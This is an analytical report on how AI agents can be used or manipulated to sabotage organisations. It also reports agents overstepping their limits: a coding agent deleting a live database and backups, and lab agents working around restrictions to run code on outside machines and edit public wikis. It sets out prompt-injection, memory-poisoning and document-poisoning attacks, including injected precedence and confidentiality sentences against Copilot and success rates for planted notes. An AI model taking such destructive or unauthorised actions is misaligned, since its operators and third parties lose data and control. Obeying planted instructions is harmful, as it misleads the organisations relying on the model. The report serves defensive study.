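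Feldman, Dant and Foulds (2024), in *Killer Apps*, were early to connect the manual with language models. They used retrieval from a document store to give GPT-4 relevant passages of the manual, and asked it how AI programs could disrupt an organisation in the same spirit. The ideas it generated included extra approval steps, misdirected documents and subtle changes to the wording of emails. They decided to try the email changes.

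Researchers asked GPT-4 to rewrite an October 2000 email in which a Duke Energy employee asked the energy company Enron for documents about a power plant called Lincoln. GPT-4 changed the plant's name to Washington, moved an emissions test from May to June, and slightly altered the name of the firm responsible for the test protocol. It also added requests for five years of safety and incident records and for information on the plant's energy use.

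The new names are weak sabotage because Feldman and colleagues had told GPT-4 to keep the subject line, which still referred to Lincoln. A recipient who knew the plant would probably have spotted the mismatch. The extra requests are more worrying because a careful buyer might make similar ones. Someone at Enron would have had to collect the documents, and Feldman and colleagues point out that such a request can become a precedent. Staff might then keep asking for five years of records long after the saboteur had gone.

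The researchers also had GPT-4 rewrite part of a program with confusing variable names and convoluted, slightly wrong explanatory comments. The program still worked, so it would have passed automatic tests, but the next programmer to change it would presumably have needed longer to understand it.

Feldman and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could write the altered texts, but they did not test on people whether readers would notice the changes or how much time anyone would lose. They also assumed that the attacker could already intercept messages. Their claim that such sabotage is very hard to distinguish from ordinary disorganisation is plausible, and the wartime manual relies on the same idea, but their examples are not evidence of how well the sabotage works.

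Later experiments have measured delay in agents. Earlier attacks of this kind usually made a model write one extremely long answer, so limiting the answer's length also limited the damage. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes an attack in which a manipulated tool prolongs its exchange with the agent over many turns, each short enough to stay within the limit. In tests with six language models, this greatly increased resource use, while most tasks still succeeded.

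*OTora* (2026) introduces a related attack that leads an agent to an outside source, chosen by the attacker, containing material that takes a lot of reasoning to process. The agent still gets the right answer, but it may exceed its budget or miss its deadline. A missed deadline can block the work rather than just slow it, because software that waits thirty seconds for a reply will treat a correct answer after forty seconds as a failure.

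An organisation that checks only whether its agents' answers are correct would miss both attacks. If it also monitors response times, it should notice them fairly soon, and otherwise when the bill arrives. A slowdown among staff is harder to detect, since few firms know precisely how long a purchase should take. Neither experiment addresses this problem, because the researchers measured effects on agents, not on the people who work with them.

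### What determines the size of the damage

Accidents show better than the Amazon Q case how much an agent can destroy. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database and the recent backups, according to its founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete them.

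The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system where developers can try things out, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume it thought belonged to staging, but the volume also held the live data. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. It reconstructed that explanation after the event, and a model's account of its own mistake is not a reliable record of what caused it.

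Crane put more of the blame on the systems around the agent, and the details support him. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent used an access token that was meant for a limited purpose but had broad permissions. The cloud provider, Railway, did not ask for confirmation. If the token had worked only in staging, the same mistake would have been a minor nuisance, which is why it makes sense to limit an agent's permissions.

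Speed matters because a fast agent can finish before a person can step in. Nobody can read a warning, understand it and stop a deletion in nine seconds. In September 2026, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported another alleged accident, in which Claude Code deleted an average of more than 450 files a second. Speed matters less to a saboteur who wants quiet changes, since one altered address a day might attract less attention than a thousand at once.

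The damage at PocketOS also spread to businesses that had never used the agent. Rental companies lost reservations, and some could find no record of customers who had arrived to collect their cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The companies noticed the losses at once. Each system that depends on the agent's work, or that the agent can reach, widens the damage, and the agent's owner may not know about all of these systems.

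How long the damage lasts depends on whether anyone can undo it. PocketOS kept its newer backups on the same volume as its live data, so they were deleted too, and the usable backup was three months old. *Claude-Powered AI Coding Tool Wipes Entire Company Database In Nine Seconds* (Kamel, 2026) reports an outage of about 30 hours. Crane and his customers reconstructed bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, but some of the data was never recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an accident in October 2026 in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season. A backup failure apparently made that accident worse too.

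A good backup can usually restore deleted files, but it is less useful against altered ones because every backup made after the change also contains the false version. If Einstein had changed a company's addresses in March and an employee noticed in June, the company would have to go back to February's records and then work out which later changes were genuine updates. Small, unnoticed changes can therefore be harder to reverse than an obvious deletion.

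The Hugging Face breach was one of several cases in 2026 in which agents caused damage by exceeding their tasks. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic acknowledged that their models had entered outside organisations' systems without authorisation during research or security tests. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* describes some of the effects. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 production machines. Other OpenAI agents edited public wiki pages and used them as message boards, and somebody later had to clean up the pages. A Meta model changed a company's internal systems, but Meta has not explained what the model changed.

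No outsider had steered these agents. Google, Meta and Anthropic traced their cases to test environments that had internet access by mistake, while OpenAI's agents worked around their restrictions. The result may still look like sabotage to the owner of an altered system. By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them, and some may not have known until then.

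### What an agent adds to ordinary malware

Attackers usually don't need AI to cause destruction. Criminals have used malware for decades to delete files, change records and lock people out of their computers. The Amazon Q hacker was able to put code into software that developers run on their own machines, and could have used a conventional wiping program, which would not have depended on a language model following instructions.

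The security company Koi, which has analysed hundreds of thousands of malicious extensions, considers the Q attack a new kind of threat. It acknowledges that ordinary malicious extensions also have broad access, but they can do only what they were programmed to do. An attacker can instead give an agent a goal and let it work out the steps on a computer the attacker has never seen. This is a real advantage, but the agent may refuse, misunderstand or stop halfway, whereas a tested program does much the same thing every time. Someone who only wants to destroy data will often be better off with malware.

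In the Salesforce case, Zenity's researchers sent text through a channel meant for customers, and an assistant with legitimate permissions made the changes they wanted. Advisor Perspectives' *Amazon's AI Coding Revealed a Dirty Little Secret* (2025) compares this use of plain language to social engineering, in which a fraudster talks an employee into doing something harmful. The researchers stole no password and installed nothing, so software that scans for malicious programs would have found none.

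Malware can also slow an organisation down, for instance by delaying every email by a day, but people would soon blame the mail server. It can't easily add two sensible requests for information to a letter about a power plant, because that takes some understanding of what the sender might want to know. A saboteur in 1944 needed a cooperative clerk in each office to add such requests, but a language model can add them to thousands of letters. Nobody has measured how many recipients would comply and how many would phone the sender to ask about them.

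## How false information enters an agent's memory and stays there

*Memory poisoning* means causing an agent to save false or harmful content in its long-term memory, where it can outlast the document it came from. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that the attacker has to succeed only once, whereas an ordinary prompt injection must be in the context each time it is to work.

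*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises well-known earlier attacks as impractical because they assumed the attacker could edit the memory store or use the agent with the victim's login. Dash and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei Canada, assume a weaker attacker. Like the pump manufacturer's suppliers, this attacker can only place text where the agent will read it, such as a web page, a document or an email, and doesn't know which model the agent uses or what its memory already contains.

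### What an agent remembers

Dash and colleagues divide long-term memory into three types. *Factual memory* contains statements about the user or the surroundings, such as the foundry's delivery time. *Experience memory* records what the agent did and how it turned out. The purchasing agent might note that it emailed a supplier about a missing test certificate and received the certificate the next day. *Procedural memory* contains reusable instructions, such as the steps for comparing bids for castings.

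The damage from a false entry depends on its type. If a foundry's delivery time is wrong, the agent still weighs it against price and quality, so a very cheap bid may win anyway. A false record of a past success gives the agent a course of action to copy. A false procedure can decide the outcome before the agent compares any bids. For example, a step that drops every foundry without a certain certificate could remove the best foundry from the ranking the buyer receives.

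Dash and colleagues consider procedural memory the higher-impact target because it controls what the agent does. That seems right for agents that act alone. But when an agent helps people make decisions, one false number may be all the attacker needs, and it looks much less unusual than a strange procedure.

### Four ways into memory

According to Dash and colleagues, agents save notes in four ways, which differ in what prompts the agent to save something and what determines the note's content.

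An agent can save information on *explicit instruction*, as when the buyer tells it to remember that the firm no longer uses a certain importer. A supplier can hide a similar instruction in a quotation, and the model may follow it because it can't reliably distinguish the buyer's instructions from the supplier's text. In one variation, the hidden instruction takes effect only when the buyer gives a routine answer, such as agreeing to something the agent has proposed.

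An agent can also save information under a *standing policy*, an instruction in its system prompt to keep whatever seems relevant or important. The model applies this instruction to everything it reads, so an attacker doesn't have to ask it to save anything. A price list that gives the foundry's delivery time as six weeks is relevant to purchasing, so the agent may save the figure whether or not it is true.

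Operators have only loose control over what a model keeps. Columbia Journalism Review describes an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from eighty ChatGPT users, which found that 28 percent contained information that European privacy law classes as sensitive. Storing that information went against OpenAI's own privacy policy. If OpenAI can't keep ChatGPT's memories within its own rules, a pump manufacturer that writes "save important facts" in a system prompt is unlikely to control precisely what its agent saves.

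False information can also enter memory through the summary of a long session. When the context fills up or the session ends, the software has the model summarise the conversation and saves the summary. This is called *compaction*. The model tends to treat repeated statements as important, so a supplier who states the same false delivery time in a quotation, a cover letter and a brochure may get it into the summary, although the agent would have ignored a single mention. Long documents also help the attacker, because they can fill the context and trigger compaction while the false statement is still in it.

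Some agents turn a *finished task into a reusable procedure*. Nous Research's agent Hermes can write one after it completes a new kind of task, recovers from an error or receives a correction. If a planted document led it to take a harmful step, the procedure will include that step. Hermes can also revise its procedures after using them, and it treats every step that ran without an error as sound. A step that excludes the best foundry produces no error, so each use can make it seem better established. Dash and colleagues describe this reinforcement as a design weakness, but they did not measure how much it grows with repeated use.

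### How a note loses its provenance

When the purchasing agent saves a note from a quotation, it may leave out the letterhead, the date and the sender's address. Dash and colleagues explain that a model can't reliably tell which part of its context a statement came from. The model may also rewrite the statement. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that memory software can summarise, filter or compress what it receives, so a poisoned note doesn't have to repeat the attacker's wording. An investigator who searches the memory for a suspicious sentence from the quotation may therefore find nothing.

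Dash and colleagues also found that software typically stores the note without a further check and has no robust way to record its origin, so when the agent reads the note later, nothing marks it as one supplier's claim. Similarly, if a buyer copies a salesman's promise onto the office whiteboard, colleagues who see it a month later will take it for something the firm knows.

Hermes also gives the note more authority, because it copies saved memory into the system prompt at the start of each session. A sentence from a supplier then appears among the operator's standing instructions, which developers train models to follow.

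### How often planted notes work

To measure these attacks, Dash and colleagues ran a set of 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. Both agents used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, with their default prompts and memory settings. In each case, the agent received an ordinary task involving material such as a file, an email or a calendar, and some of the material contained planted text. The researchers inspected the agent's memory after the session, then asked a related question in a new session to see whether the planted content affected the answer. Another language model judged the results, and the researchers checked a random sample by hand.

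They report two rates. The *write rate* is the share of all cases in which the agent saved the planted content or a paraphrase of it. The *later-effect rate* is the share of successful writes that went on to influence the agent in the new session. The later-effect rate leaves out failed writes, so a rate of 50 percent would not mean that half of all attacks worked.

| Attack | OpenClaw: write rate | OpenClaw: later-effect rate | Hermes: write rate | Hermes: later-effect rate |
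|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request to save | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Request that waits for a routine reply | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False record of a past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Harmful step in a new procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
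| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

OpenClaw doesn't turn finished tasks into procedures, so it faced only 3,000 of the cases.

Each agent faced 600 attempts to plant a plausible false fact, the attack closest to a wrong delivery time. OpenClaw saved the false fact in 50 cases (8.33 percent), and about three of those (5.93 percent) influenced a later session, or roughly 0.5 percent of all attempts. Hermes saved it in 387 cases (64.5 percent), and 163 of those (42.12 percent) influenced a later session, or about 27 percent of all attempts. The attack was therefore around 55 times as likely to work on Hermes, although three cases are too few for a precise comparison.

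Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how freely each agent saves and reloads its memory. Hermes has a more permissive policy on what to save, condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters (less than a page of text), and loads its saved memory into every new session. OpenClaw saves less and consults its memory only when it calls a search tool, so a false note can remain unread.

This explanation fits the numbers well, but the researchers compared two finished products that also differ in other ways. A proper test would change one memory setting at a time in a single agent. If the researchers are right, operators face a trade-off, because an agent that remembers more is also more useful on long projects. Hermes's design would appeal both to a manufacturer that wants its agent to recall every supplier's habits and to an attacker, because it retains more information.

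Disguised attacks may be at least as dangerous as plainly worded ones. Attacks with recognisable instructions worked better on OpenClaw on average, as Dash and colleagues say, but OpenClaw saved false records of past successes more often than it obeyed direct requests to save information. Disguised attacks are also harder to filter out, since a false delivery time, for example, contains no suspicious command.

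Results could differ with a model other than GPT-OSS-120B. The tests were also partly artificial because, for email, chat and web tasks, the researchers put the planted text directly in the prompt and told the agent to treat it as untrusted. A real agent may get no such warning, which would help the attacker, but it may also never open the page containing the planted text.

### Notes that lie dormant

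The purchasing agent might save a false note about castings in March and then buy gaskets for months, so its work would look normal until the next castings contract. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) calls this *sleeper memory poisoning* and measures it in six language models.

The researchers paired 700 documents, including news articles, legal filings, emails and code, with false notes that an attacker might want an assistant to save about its user. Five hundred of the notes concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details. The other 200 were meant to change what an agent does. One was a false claim that the user wants a liability clause left out of finished job-offer letters. This would be sabotage that the person who approves the letters might not notice.

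To find wording that made assistants save the notes, the researchers had a language model write attempts and then criticise the ones that failed. They reused the best wording across all the documents. With it, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8 percent of the notes about preferences and beliefs, compared with 4.2 percent under an older method that hid the false claim in an invented customer review. An operator who tests an agent only with crude attacks could therefore greatly underestimate how vulnerable it is.

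Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant of the six models, saving 64.2 percent of the notes about preferences and beliefs but only 6.5 percent of those meant to change an agent's actions. The other five models saved between 67 and 97 percent of the action notes. These figures are for assistants in which the model decides what to save. When a separate program monitored the conversation and saved the notes, the rates were generally lower, though DeepSeek V4-Pro's stayed above 80 percent.

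The model only partly explains how often an agent saves false notes. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer when the researchers gave it the prompts and memory tools of a rival's assistant. The pump manufacturer would therefore have to test its own agent, because a rate measured for the same model in another product could be badly off. Notes for commercial manipulation and sabotage were among the easiest to plant and false personal details were harder, which is the opposite of what an organisation worried about suppliers and saboteurs would want.

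Pulipaka and colleagues then tested 400 of the notes in new conversations without the original document. Half of the later questions were related to the note. The ranges below cover the six models, and the usage rates count only cases where the software had retrieved the note.

| Type of note and stage | Related question | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|
| Preference or belief: note retrieved | 90–95% | 3–8% |
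| Preference or belief: note used | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Agent action: note retrieved | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Agent action: note used | 60–89% | 6–17% |

A false note therefore mostly stays inactive until somebody asks about its subject, and then it usually reaches the model, so a general check of the agent is unlikely to find it. A tester at the pump manufacturer who asks about gaskets, invoices and holidays could get correct answers from an agent that will recommend the wrong foundry in October.

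Pulipaka and colleagues also worked out how often an attack succeeded from start to finish. With related questions, notes about preferences and beliefs affected the assistant in 41.0 to 73.9 percent of attempts, depending on the model. For action notes, the range was 3.0 to 66.0 percent. The low end must belong to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely saved those notes. With unrelated questions, the success rate did not exceed 5 percent for any model.

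The researchers also tried attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and each assistant saved 24 of 25 false notes. They had chosen attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the result confirms that the problem exists in real products but is weak evidence of how often attacks would succeed. In the laboratory they sometimes had to rely on leaked or reconstructed system prompts, because companies don't publish all the details of their memory systems. They also tested each note in only one later conversation, so their results can't show what happens to a false note while an agent works through dozens of further tasks.

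### Effects over many sessions

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed single planted passages through long series of tasks. The researchers, from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Microsoft, built 155 series of 3 to 60 tasks each, covering office work, travel planning, banking and workplace chat. The agent began every task with an empty context, so it could know about earlier tasks only from its memory or from changes it had made to files and accounts.

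The attacker planted one passage in the result of one tool call, usually during the first task, and then did nothing more. The passage might tell the agent to transfer ten dollars to a certain account or to recommend a certain hotel. Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems (A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta, Mem0 and Memora), mostly with the model GPT-5.6 Luna. They recorded the share of series of tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted at least once after the task with the planted passage, and the share of all later tasks in which it did so.

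When all the tasks in a series were of one kind, a simply worded passage affected at least one later task in 14.5 percent of series with Mem0 and 45.7 percent with A-MEM. The other memory systems fell in between. After the researchers had a language model improve the wording for each system, the rates ranged from 30.1 percent with Graphiti to 71.0 percent with A-MEM.

The improved wording often had little effect at first. With A-MEM, the agent obeyed in 19.4 percent of the tasks in which it first read the passage, but in 44.0 percent of later tasks. The rate was higher in later tasks with all five memory systems. An operator who tests only whether an agent obeys a malicious document while reading it would therefore miss much of the harm.

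#### How one note becomes several

Yang and colleagues distinguish *persistence*, where the original false note stays in memory and the agent reads it again, from *propagation*, where false content spreads to other notes. Suppose the purchasing agent reads that the foundry needs six weeks and ranks it last. It then saves a note of the ranking and the reason. At the next contract, its memory contains two consistent notes, although both come from one false quotation.

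False content spread to other notes in all five memory systems. In later tasks where A-MEM gave the agent any poisoned notes, content that had spread was present about 40 percent of the time with the simple wording and about 63 percent with the improved wording. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching notes can make a false instruction look like an established requirement. They didn't test that directly, but it would explain why the improved attacks both spread more and worked more often. Deleting the original note may not be enough, because the false content can remain in other notes.

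#### Whether the harm grows

The total harm grows with every affected decision, but the chance that any one decision goes wrong usually falls over time. In series that mixed several kinds of work, four of the five memory systems had a smaller share of affected tasks more than 30 tasks after the attack than in the first ten. In the fifth, Letta, the share stayed at around 15 percent. Letta includes a small set of core notes in every context, and the false instruction had been saved in them.

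Yang and colleagues also filled the memory with about 48 harmless conversations before the attack, which made it more like the memory of an agent that has been in use for some time. The false notes were then among many that could be placed in the context. Letta, previously the worst affected in mixed series, no longer followed the attacker's instructions in any later task. With Graphiti, some form of the planted text entered the memory every time, but it reached the agent in only 5.3 percent of later tasks.

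Memora obeyed in 5.3 percent of later tasks under these conditions, but at least one task went wrong in 45.2 percent of series. The second figure is much higher because each series had about 21 later tasks on average. If 5.3 percent of an agent's decisions are corrupt, a manager who reviews ten at random has about a 58 percent chance of seeing no corrupt ones.

The tasks were sandboxed, with one planted passage per series, and no real supplier had an interest in the result. Sending ten dollars to a stranger is also more conspicuous than shifting a ranking, so the rates may not carry over to subtle false facts. The comparison between memory systems is rough because they return different amounts of text to the model. An established memory does not always protect an agent. When the researchers planted the improved passage halfway through a series, the share of later tasks affected fell from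 46.3 to 6.7 percent for Letta but rose slightly for Mem0, from 21.0 to 25.0 percent.

### Companies that already try it

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that businesses were trying to plant favourable notes about themselves in the memories of AI assistants. Its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic for 60 days and found over 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services and software. All the prompts came from legitimate businesses, one of which sold security products.

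The companies placed the prompts behind buttons and links that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source, or something similar. Some prompts also tried to put whole passages of advertising into memory. Free tools made this easy, and their makers advertised them as a way for websites to build a presence in AI memory.

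Here the assistant saves a note because it is explicitly told to, but the instruction arrives in the box where the user normally types. Even an assistant that could perfectly separate its user's requests from other people's documents might obey, because the request appears to come from the user. At the pump manufacturer, a buyer could click such a button on a foundry's website in spring and forget it before she asks for a recommendation in autumn. The note might also help people other than the foundry. Microsoft warns that an assistant told to trust a website may also trust comments that strangers have posted there.

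Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't say how many people clicked, how many assistants saved a note, or whether anybody bought anything as a result. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider on poisoned advice is hypothetical. The effect of the prompts varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in its assistant, Copilot.

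The count may be too low, because a review of email traffic will miss many buttons that appear only on web pages. Some later accounts overstate it. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, reports over 50 companies, apparently because the number of prompts was mistaken for the number of companies. An agent that retrieves that entry could easily save the wrong figure, even though nobody meant to deceive it.

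## How false documents corrupt answers and multiply

*Document poisoning* means placing false or manipulative documents where agents will retrieve them, such as on a shared drive. An attacker can do this without access to any agent. An agent's long-term memory may serve only that agent, but the whole organisation uses a shared drive, so the false text can reach everyone who asks about its subject.

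### From a document to an answer

Suppose a buyer at the pump manufacturer asks the agent how long the foundry takes to deliver castings. The retrieval software has already split the firm's documents into blocks and computed a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, for each block. The split alone can favour a false or outdated document. If a delivery record opens with a warning that its figures are provisional, and the warning ends up in a different block from the delivery time, the agent may retrieve the time without the warning.

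The software has to repeat this work when documents change. RoyChowdhury and colleagues explain that practical systems do this at intervals, because updating everything before each question would slow down answers. The agent works from old copies between updates.

When the buyer asks her question, the software looks for matching blocks. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, describe this step with a formula. For a question *Q* and a block of text *T*,

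score(*Q*, *T*) = Sim(*f*(*Q*), *g*(*T*))

Here *f* and *g* are the programs that turn the question and the block into embeddings, and Sim measures their similarity. The software keeps the *k* blocks with the highest scores, where *k* is usually a small number such as 5. A sentence saying that the foundry delivers in six weeks would score almost the same as one saying three, whoever wrote it. Because the software keeps only *k* blocks, several false ones can also displace a true one.

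The software then adds the chosen blocks to the context, along with the question and the system prompt. *TRIS* (2026), a paper on filtering out poisoned documents, points out that such systems trust retrieved evidence by default. A false block can state a wrong fact, and it can also contain an instruction that the model may follow.

Finally, the model writes an answer, often with links to the documents it used. The buyer can open a link to see who wrote the source, but the model's output determines which links appear, so a manipulative block can influence those too. A working link to a false delivery record may only make her more confident in the wrong number.

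### How few false documents it takes

Zou and colleagues show that a planted text can change an answer only if the software retrieves it and the model gives the attacker's answer after reading it. These conditions can conflict. A text that only repeated the question would match it perfectly but answer nothing, while a persuasive false statement might match the question too poorly for the software to retrieve it.

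The researchers wrote texts that met both conditions. Their attacker chose a set of questions and a false answer to each, for example that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. The attacker could not read the document store or query the model. In one test, the researchers added five false texts per question to a store of 2,681,468 genuine ones. The model gave the attacker's answer to 97 percent of the questions, even though the attacker did not know how the software computed its embeddings. Five earlier methods each succeeded less than 70 percent of the time.

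A store of millions of documents therefore offers little protection, because a false text about the foundry competes only with the handful that mention the foundry's delivery times.

The 97 percent figure is probably too high for most real attacks. If the software retrieves five blocks, five false texts can fill every place, and the model may receive nothing true. The attacker also knew the exact questions, but a dishonest supplier can easily guess only that buyers will ask about delivery times, not how they will word the question.

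Later attacks use fewer documents. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allows the attacker one text per question and still reports better results than earlier methods. One text can't fill all five retrieval slots, so it may have to override true passages in the same context. *ToxicRAG* (2026) sets the same limit. It counts retrieval as successful if any planted document is retrieved, even one written for another question, so it may overstate how often the intended document is retrieved. A more useful measure is whether the final answer adopts the false claim, which the paper judges by meaning rather than exact wording.

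Other attackers plant documents to make an assistant refuse to answer. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists two such attacks, Blocker and MutedRAG. It groups them with PoisonedRAG and with RoyChowdhury and colleagues' study of Microsoft's Copilot, because all involve inserting harmful content before retrieval, which can then affect the answers to many later questions.

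### The false sales report

In 2024, RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested Copilot for Microsoft 365, which retrieved documents from SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files. They invented a company in which a regional manager writes a report on fleece jacket sales. The manager gives winter sales in the north of the region as $11.1 million, up 65 percent on the previous quarter, and recommends expanding.

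A saleswoman who wants to harm the company then saves a false report to the shared drive. The report lists northern sales as $1.1 million, down 65 percent, and recommends closing the region's sales operations.

This first attempt failed because Copilot retrieved the true sales figures along with the saleswoman's false ones. When the sales director asked about jacket sales, it described both reports and linked to each. A director who read that sales had both risen and fallen would presumably have asked who wrote the second report, and the saleswoman would have had to explain it.

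#### Four ways to make it work

The researchers then added to the false report short sentences that the model would treat as instructions, such as a claim that the report took precedence over all others. With that claim anywhere in the text, Copilot answered from the false report alone. The director could still follow a link to the saleswoman's document, but the answer no longer contained a contradiction to make him suspicious.

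Another sentence made Copilot leave out the citation, on the pretext of privacy. The director could refuse to trust any answer without a source, but Copilot would then be of little use to him. He might instead assume that an answer without a source came from Copilot's general knowledge, and trust it more than he should.

When the false report contained text saying it was confidential, Copilot refused to answer and also withheld the manager's genuine report, which nobody had marked confidential. A junior employee could use this to keep an executive from getting any answer on a subject, at least until the executive searched for the files by hand.

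Finally, Copilot kept using a stored copy of the saleswoman's report in its answers after she had deleted the file, and its link to the report led to an error page. The same weakness could expose a secret document that someone shared by mistake, even if they deleted it straight away.

#### How long the effects took

The researchers timed the effects by asking Copilot the same question repeatedly until the answer changed. The drive held between 100 and 500 genuine documents on the subject, and the researchers added either one or ten false documents for every hundred genuine ones.

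| Effect | 100 genuine documents, 1 false | 500 genuine documents, 50 false |
|---|---|---|
| True report disappears | 74 seconds | 406 seconds |
| Citation disappears | 213 seconds | 687 seconds |
| Copilot refuses to answer | 284 seconds | 712 seconds |
| Citation disappears, when the true report already has | 38 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Copilot refuses, when the true report has already disappeared | 57 seconds | 138 seconds |

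Adding false documents slowed the attack, which the researchers attributed to the extra time Copilot needed to process them. Restricting the saleswoman's access also slowed it. With 500 genuine documents and five false ones, the true report took 336 seconds to disappear if she could open all the genuine documents, and 587 seconds if she could open only half. These delays would matter little to an employee who saves a false report the evening before a meeting.

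The effect after deletion was much shorter. Copilot kept using the false report for about 42 seconds after the saleswoman deleted it, or about 74 seconds if she kept the file and removed only the false text. To exploit this delay, she would have to know almost to the minute when the director was going to ask. Deletion helps her far more if somebody has already saved one of Copilot's answers.

#### How far to trust the result

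RoyChowdhury and colleagues report delays but no success rates, so their study doesn't show how often the added sentences failed. They tested one product, with an attacker who could already save files to the company's drive, and no real director read the answers. One of the researchers, Mohit Tiwari, is also chief executive of the security company Symmetry Systems, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

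The answers printed in the study give northern sales as $11.1 million, down 65 percent, which combines the amount from the true report with the percentage fall from the false one. The researchers may have made a mistake, or Copilot may have mixed the two documents. If Copilot did, the director might have found the answer more believable, because he could have recognised the amount.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues say on their website that other retrieval systems have the same problem, which they blame on poor control over who can read and write documents. They advise customers to use Microsoft's Prompt Shields, which checks prompts and retrieved documents for signs of an attack, and Microsoft Purview, which can separate groups of data and flag employees who may be a threat. A customer who used both might have been safer even in 2024.

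The delays describe Copilot as it was then and don't show how the current version behaves. Microsoft's February 2026 report on memory poisoning suggests that the company has since strengthened Copilot, but the report covers links that fill in a user's prompt, not false files on a company drive.

### How one record becomes three documents

If the director asks Copilot for a summary and saves it to the shared drive, two documents now contain the false sales figures. Copilot may retrieve the summary when a colleague asks about jackets, and the colleague may save that answer too. The saleswoman can meanwhile delete her report. RoyChowdhury and colleagues call this a cascading attack. They report combining two of the effects in an experiment, first making the true report disappear and then deleting the false one, but they give no numerical results.

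Someone does have to save the answer in time. After the saleswoman deleted her report, Copilot still used it in chat for those 42 seconds but would not write a new document from it. Having to save the answer is not much of an obstacle in an office where people routinely paste answers into memos.

The same thing could happen at the pump manufacturer. The foundry delivers castings in three weeks, and its quotation says so.

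| Month | What happens | Documents that say six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| March | A clerk saves a false delivery record | Delivery record |
| April | A buyer asks the agent for a review of suppliers and files it | Delivery record, supplier review |
| May | A production planner asks the agent for delivery times and puts them in a schedule | Delivery record, supplier review, production schedule |
| June | The clerk deletes her record | Supplier review, production schedule |
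| July | The agent compares bids for castings, and a second buyer files the comparison | Supplier review, production schedule, bid comparison |

In September, a new buyer asks about the foundry. The agent finds three documents from three colleagues, all with the same figure of six weeks. If she follows the links, she will find real documents written in good faith, with no obvious sign that they all depend on one record that no longer exists. Someone would have to trace every copy to correct the error.

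The foundry's quotation still gives a delivery time of three weeks, but three documents now contradict it. If the software retrieves only three blocks, the quotation may not reach the model at all. Because the false number puts the foundry last in the ranking, the manufacturer doesn't order from it. No castings arrive after three weeks, which would have been the most likely way to discover the error.

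A filter that searches for hidden instructions would pass all three documents, since they are ordinary office papers. A typing error or something the agent made up could spread in the same way.

The closest measurement of this process is in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers altered the model behind one agent so that it gave false answers to certain questions and invented supporting evidence. They then put it in a group chat with four other agents for three rounds. After the chat, the other four gave the false answers in 22 to 51 percent of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions.

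The researchers then stored 1,000 such conversations, each split into 15 passages, and had agents answer the questions using only the store. Only one stored conversation concerned each question, but the agents still gave the false answer in 18.5 to 50.7 percent of cases. They tended to give it more often when they retrieved more passages. With one model, Vicuna 7B, the share of false answers on one set of questions rose from 27 percent with one passage to 40.5 percent with ten.

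False statements can therefore outlast the conversation in which an agent made them. But these were small models from 2023 and 2024, and the attacker had to alter a model's parameters, which few suppliers could do. The store also held no separate, accurate document on each question, like the manufacturer's quotation. The researchers stopped after one round of storage and did not measure how often a false statement leads to a second and third document, so the growth in the table is plausible, but its rate is unknown.

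### When one agent passes an error to another

Organisations increasingly divide work between agents. The pump manufacturer might have one agent collect facts about suppliers and another rank the bids. The first agent can then pass a false delivery time to the second in a message, without anyone saving a document.

The ranking agent might catch the error if it also has the foundry's quotation. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of handover in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* by giving a receiving agent a question and the evidence it needed, such as passages of text or a description of a database. They compared its answers with and without a message from another agent, using five receiving models and five sets of questions.

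Without a message, the receivers reliably answered 2,667 questions correctly. With the message, they got 297 of those wrong, or 11.1 percent. In the worst combination of model and question set, the figure was 32 percent. Some of the messages were correct, so the rate after a false message must be higher than 11.1 percent. The researchers examined 82 of the answers that changed from right to wrong and found that 77 repeated the exact error in the message, so the receivers had not simply become confused.

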